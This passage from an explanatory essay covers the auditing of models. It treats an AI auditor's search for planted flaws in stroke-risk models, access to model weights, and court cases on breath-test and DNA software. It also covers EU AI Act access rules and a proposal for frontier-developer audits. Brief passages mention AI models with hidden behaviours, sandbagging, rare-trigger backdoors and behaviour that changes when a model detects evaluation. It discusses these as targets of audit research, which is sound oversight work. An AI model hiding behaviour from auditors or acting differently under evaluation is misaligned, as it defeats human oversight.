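- Reversed risk factor: *δ* = −2(*f*(**x**) − *f*(**x**₀)), where **x**₀ is the same patient with that factor at its reference value.

In the reversed case, the flawed model's prediction *f*′ satisfies

*f*′(**x**) − *f*(**x**₀) = −(*f*(**x**) − *f*(**x**₀))

so a factor that used to raise the risk lowers it by the same amount.

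Astra audited each of the 32 models three times through a calculator that returned only predictions, without knowing which models had a planted flaw. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts on the flawed models. All three failures were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed factors. Because the three attempts on each model always agreed, the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, for which Liu and Yang give a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. A script they wrote found all 24 flaws. They knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment didn't test how well it would find an unexpected kind.

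Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. They later sorted the failures:

| Reports that failed the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of these reports were therefore trivial rather than invented. Four-fifths of all the reports concerned steps, and two of the four kinds of model predict in steps by design.

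Even so, a hospital with one model would struggle to use the results. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on models with no planted flaw, and it listed more problems for these models than for the flawed ones, so a report is almost no evidence of a planted flaw. When Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 attempts, but it usually listed something first for clean models too. In those 21 attempts, the first item passed the check only six times, and 11 times Liu and Yang could not find it in the model. They suggest that a program should check every report against the model before a person reads it.

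### When access to the internals helps

These flaws were easy to find with queries. The underestimated groups made up 6% to 13% of patients, and a random sample of 50 patients has about a 95% chance of including someone from a 6% group. Astra could also choose its inputs. One reversed factor, unconsciousness, affected only 1% of patients, but an auditor can set it to "yes" in every query. The stroke models had 25 inputs, mostly yes-or-no questions, which form only 300 pairs. A device number is a single input, but it has 4.3 billion possible values, and knowing the dose for one doesn't help predict the dose for the next.

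The stroke study also can't show whether access to the weights would have helped to find the flaws. Liu and Yang added the flaws in the tool that returned the predictions, so the models' weights did not contain them. They compared black-box and white-box access only on two clean networks, where Astra's descriptions were about equally accurate with either.

The language-model experiments compare methods, whereas Casper and colleagues' conclusion is about access. An auditor who has the weights can also use every black-box method, including prefilling and plain-text continuation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. The success of those methods is therefore a poor argument for limiting auditors to chat, which revealed the hidden behaviour in only 35.5% of AuditBench attempts. It does suggest a compromise, in which developers who want to keep their weights secret offer auditors these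 methods through a special interface.

Access to a model's internals is more useful when the outputs are ambiguous, as with sandbagging, and when somebody has to repair the model. Claude repaired each of the 16 radiotherapy networks whose flaw it had identified, changing a median of three numbers per network. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked, but it changed nearly every number, and the training examples included the cases that the network got wrong. Whoever repairs a model needs its weights, though O'Neil would argue that repairs are not the auditor's job.

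Access to activations may not be enough to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. The Taboo model could refuse a question without using its secret. Similarly, a backdoor may leave no recognisable trace in the activations until its trigger appears. In that case, the auditor has to look for it in the weights or the training data. Claude found only one of the three triggers in the radiotherapy networks from their weights, although each network had just 433 weights and the trigger covered a range of tumour volumes rather than a single value.

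## When courts and regulators can demand source code or model access

In the auditing experiments, the researchers decided what the auditors could see, but outside a laboratory the maker usually decides, as Huawei did when it gave British evaluators its source code. Anyone who wants more than the maker offers needs a legal power to demand it. Makers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, help attackers and take up their engineers' time. Those who demand access cite public safety or, in criminal cases, the defendant's right to a fair trial. Judges in New Jersey weighed these arguments in two cases where software had produced evidence against defendants.

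### The breath-test software in *State v. Chun*

New Jersey's police measured the alcohol in drivers' breath with the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger. A high enough reading was sufficient for a conviction, so twenty defendants challenged the machine. The state's Supreme Court appointed a retired judge to investigate. Draeger at first refused to show its source code, so the judge had to rely on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples of known alcohol concentration. In February 2007, he found the machine reliable, subject to some changes.

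Before deciding *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed a review of a breath-testing device's source code because constitutional rights were at stake and the manufacturer, Draeger, had by then joined the case. The judges still saw "rather considerable force" in the argument that a device's workings matter little if its answers are consistently right. An order in *State v. Chun* limited the review to whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests.

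The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. Two breaths give four readings. If these differ too much, the driver gives a third breath, which brings the total to six readings. The machine then reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops every digit after the second decimal place.

The programmer had set aside memory for only four readings. When there were six, the program corrupted the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead. Suppose a driver's readings, as percentages of alcohol in the blood, are these:

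| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.105 | 0.103 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The second and third breaths agree, but the first differs too much from both to count. The result should be 0.079, reported as 0.07. The error would make it 0.082, reported as 0.08, New Jersey's legal limit. Tests with a bottled solution would probably never have revealed the error, because readings of the same solution agree and the machine then does not require a third sample.

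An expert for Draeger found the error, and the company's programmer, Brian Shaffer, admitted making it. The judges still allowed the affected tests as evidence because the printed reports listed all six readings correctly. They attached a worksheet to their order so that prosecutors could recalculate each result and courts could check it.

The judges found the review's other points less serious. The program gave later infrared measurements more weight. It averaged the first two, then averaged the running result with each new one, so with four measurements the weights were 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. The judges accepted this because the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs. A feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error had been switched off, and the judges ordered it switched back on. A defence expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but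 the judges regarded most of his complaints as matters of style.

Both teams of independent experts missed the code's correction for ageing fuel cells, which react more slowly and give readings that are too low. If the machine's self-test detected this, the code raised the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. With an infrared reading of 0.100 and a fuel-cell reading of 0.092, for example, it could raise the fuel-cell reading to 0.094. The court learned of this only when Shaffer mentioned it near the end of his testimony. The judges thought the adjustment scientifically sound, but it meant that the two measurements were not independent, contrary to Draeger's claim.

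A change that affected many more cases was discovered without the source code. Between two versions of the software, the State had doubled the permitted difference between readings, which almost eliminated third breaths. Test records from a town that used the old version and a county that used the new one showed the effect. The judges restored the stricter rule, under which all four readings must lie within 0.005 or 5% of their average, whichever is greater. In one of their examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. They average 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091, and the 0.080 reading makes the whole test inadmissible.

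The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the Alcotest was reliable enough for its results to be evidence, on conditions that included the following:

- The State had to recheck existing results, and have the memory error corrected in the next version.
- Only Draeger could change the software, and every printed report had to show which version had produced it.
- The State had to give specific public notice of future changes and recalibrate each machine every six months instead of every year.
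- Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training on the device.

The judges declined to appoint an independent software company to review later versions. A code review also could not protect drivers from mistakes in using the Alcotest machine. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the New Jersey Supreme Court was still dealing with a police sergeant's improper calibration checks, which had called more than 20,000 test results into question.

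### The DNA software in *State v. Pickett*

In April 2017, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's path. Some of the DNA samples were too poor for traditional analysis, so the State sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask.

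TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(data if the suspect contributed) / P(data if an unrelated person did)

A ratio of a million means that the data would be a million times more probable if the suspect's DNA was in the sample than if it was not. To calculate these probabilities, the program must model how DNA from several people overlaps, how fragments go missing and how contamination adds others.

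Before the trial, a judge held a hearing to decide whether the relevant scientific fields generally accepted the method. The defence asked for the source code. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, replied that it was a trade secret and that more than thirty validation studies showed that the program worked. The company offered to let a defence expert inspect the code if the expert worked under supervision, took notes only by hand and accepted an automatic $1 million liability for any breach. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years. The trial judge refused to order more access than the company had offered.

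In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed a trial court's refusal to allow an independent review of TrueAllele's source code. Eighteen courts elsewhere had rejected similar requests. The first to rule on the program, a Pennsylvania court in 2012, reasoned that scientists can validate a program without its source code and cited two published studies, both co-written by TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin. Later courts relied on that ruling, and the New Jersey judges called the result a "house of cards".

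The judges found the validation studies insufficient for several reasons. Perlin was an author of six of the seven published in peer-reviewed journals. None of the studies checked whether the code correctly implemented the published method. The judges also counted computer science among the fields whose acceptance mattered, and computer scientists had told them that verification in their field requires the code.

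Experience with two competing programs supported this. New York City had used its own program, FST, in thousands of prosecutions. FST had also passed validation studies, but when a court released its code, reviewers found that it dropped some of the data from the calculation without telling the user. The city later stopped using it. The evidence about STRmix, a commercial program, is weaker. The judges said source-code review had uncovered errors affecting sixty cases, but acknowledged that testing had found STRmix's errors first. Two weeks later, STRmix (2021) complained that outside groups had given the court some incorrect information about its program.

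The judges also argued that a likelihood ratio has no true value. A breath test can be compared with a blood sample, but nobody can measure what the ratio for a stain on a revolver ought to be. This is correct for a single sample, but black-box tests can reveal more than it suggests. Averaged over people who did not contribute, a correct ratio comes to 1:

Σ P(*x* if unrelated) · LR(*x*) = Σ P(*x* if contributed) = 1

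where *x* runs over all possible data. At most one non-contributor in a million should therefore score a million or more, and testers can check this with mixtures made from known people's DNA. By the rule of three, though, they would need about three million independent comparisons without such a score, and the result would apply only to mixtures like those they tested. People have less need of the code when they can check each result, as they can in a voting system with software independence.

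The decision does not give every defendant the code. Once a company has shown that the code is a trade secret, the defendant must show a particular need for it. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division told trial judges to consider four things:

1. whether there is a rational basis for the request, including what the defence's expert says about it;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how a court can protect the company's intellectual property;
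4. any other relevant facts of the case.

Pickett met this test. His expert had reviewed the code of STRmix and FST and explained why he needed to run TrueAllele's code as well as read it. The judges answered the trade-secret objection with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and punishes misuse. They pointed out that a model order for patent disputes, in which competitors see each other's code, lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic damages.

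They also cited *Chun* as a case in which the Supreme Court had ordered Draeger to disclose its code. This overstates *Chun*, because the first investigation went ahead without the code and the review took place only after Draeger joined the proceedings. *Pickett* went further by holding that a defendant can be entitled to the code over the maker's objection. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the State's lawyers then filed a motion for reconsideration.

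### The order of access in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives access to public authorities and puts source code near the end of the queue. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under Article 74(12), national authorities can obtain the documentation of such a system and the data its makers used for training, validation and testing, as far as their work requires it. Article 74(13) adds the source code, on a reasoned request, but only if two conditions hold:

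- The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements.
- Tests, audits and checks based on the maker's data and documents have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Trying simpler evidence first saves effort and protects trade secrets when that evidence is enough. But the second condition could be hard to meet when the code matters most. A million random tests of the dose calculator would probably all pass, and the authority would still have to argue that they were insufficient. Pickett had to explain what other tests could not show, but he did not have to exhaust them first.

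According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, 2 August 2028. Until those duties apply, authorities have little reason to demand source code under Article 74(13) to check compliance with them.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under the European Commission instead. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient, or when it needs to investigate Europe-wide risks. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts. If the developer refuses access, Article 101 lets the Commission fine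 it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, which is too recent for much practice to have developed.

Before the Commission asks for source code under Article 92, it must find the developer's information insufficient, unless it is investigating a systemic risk. It must also give its reasons, but it doesn't have to exhaust every other test first. Neither article gives any rights to a patient, customer or defendant whom a system has harmed.

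### What "source code" covers in a neural network

If TrueAllele were a neural network, Pickett's expert would find out much less from its source code, because what the network had learned would be in its weights. If a court ordered a developer to hand over only "the source code", the expert might not get the weights.

Pickett's lawyers avoided a similar problem by listing what they needed. Their list could be adapted to a neural network roughly as follows:

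| What Pickett's lawyers requested | Nearest equivalent for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Source code of the version used in the case | Weights, running code and standing instructions of the version used |
| Outside code that the program depends on | The base model, filters and other components |
| Design and development documents | Training data, training code and records of how people rated answers |
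| Data and unexpected results from validation studies | Internal tests, including failed ones |
| Records of bugs, crashes and updates | Records of incidents and model changes |

Parts of the AI Act provide for access without using the words "source code". Article 74(12) lets authorities obtain a high-risk system's training data before they may ask for its code. That suits neural networks quite well, since a planted keyword can be easy to see in the data even when it can't be read from the weights. For systems that an independent certification body must approve, Annex VII gives that body access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", which would include the weights. This access is also a last resort, and makers of many high-risk systems may assess their own products. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the Commission could reasonably argue that the phrase "further appropriate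 technical means" includes them.

An expert may find it harder to justify a request for weights than one for code. Pickett's expert could point to errors that earlier reviewers had found in similar programs. An expert on neural networks would have much less evidence to cite, and in that evidence auditors with the weights often did no better than those who could only query the model. The case for disclosure would be stronger if the expert named a particular test, such as steering the model so that it no longer detects that it is being evaluated, then checking whether its behaviour changes.

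Weights are also riskier to disclose. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately and remove its safeguards by further training, whereas a thief with the source code for a DNA program still has to build a business around it. A court or regulator therefore has good reason to keep the weights on the developer's computers. But the expert must be able to run tests there, record activations and keep the results, because handwritten notes, which were impractical for 170,000 lines of code, would be useless for billions of numbers.

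Access may also come too late. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that some of the evidence closest to an incident, such as the activations and the full text the model was working from, exists only briefly, and developers rarely save it. They also find no standard procedure for outside investigators to obtain evidence from a provider. The judges in *Chun* could correct old results because the Alcotest had printed every reading. Developers would need to keep comparable records before an incident for a later court order to be of much use.

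### Proposed audits of frontier developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that auditors routinely get deep access to AI companies, instead of waiting for a dispute. Their proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose models are at most a year behind the most capable ones. They write that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. When a developer grants more access, it is usually under a private contract, and the developer can influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish.

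They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, by how much an audit takes on trust:

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and it considers risks across the whole company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
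- AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, leave progressively fewer assumptions unchecked, until at AAL-4 the auditors can rule out serious deception. The proposal calls for research and trial audits to make them possible.

The access should be in proportion to the level and to the questions the auditors need to answer. It can include model internals, training processes, governance records, interviews with staff and records of how the company uses its computing power, which could show, for instance, that it had trained a model it did not mention. Interviews can reveal things that technical review misses. In *Chun*, a programmer's testimony revealed the adjustment that both teams of code reviewers had overlooked.

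Besides source code and the models a company sells, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the models it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how it makes decisions about safety. An audit of one model could miss a danger that arises from how the company deploys it.

They suggest protecting confidential material by having a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. If even that is too risky, an AI system could analyse or summarise the material for the auditors. The auditors would then have to trust that system, and if it were the company's own model, the audit would again depend partly on the company. The public would get a summary or an edited report, while the company's board, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full version.

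Readers of the public version would then have to trust the auditors, whom the audited company may be paying. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Another body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States.

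The proposal gives nobody a right to enter a company. It suggests that governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence, and that clearer insurance rules would give developers another reason to agree to audits. A company that doesn't sell to governments could still refuse an audit unless a law such as the AI Act gave someone the power to require one.
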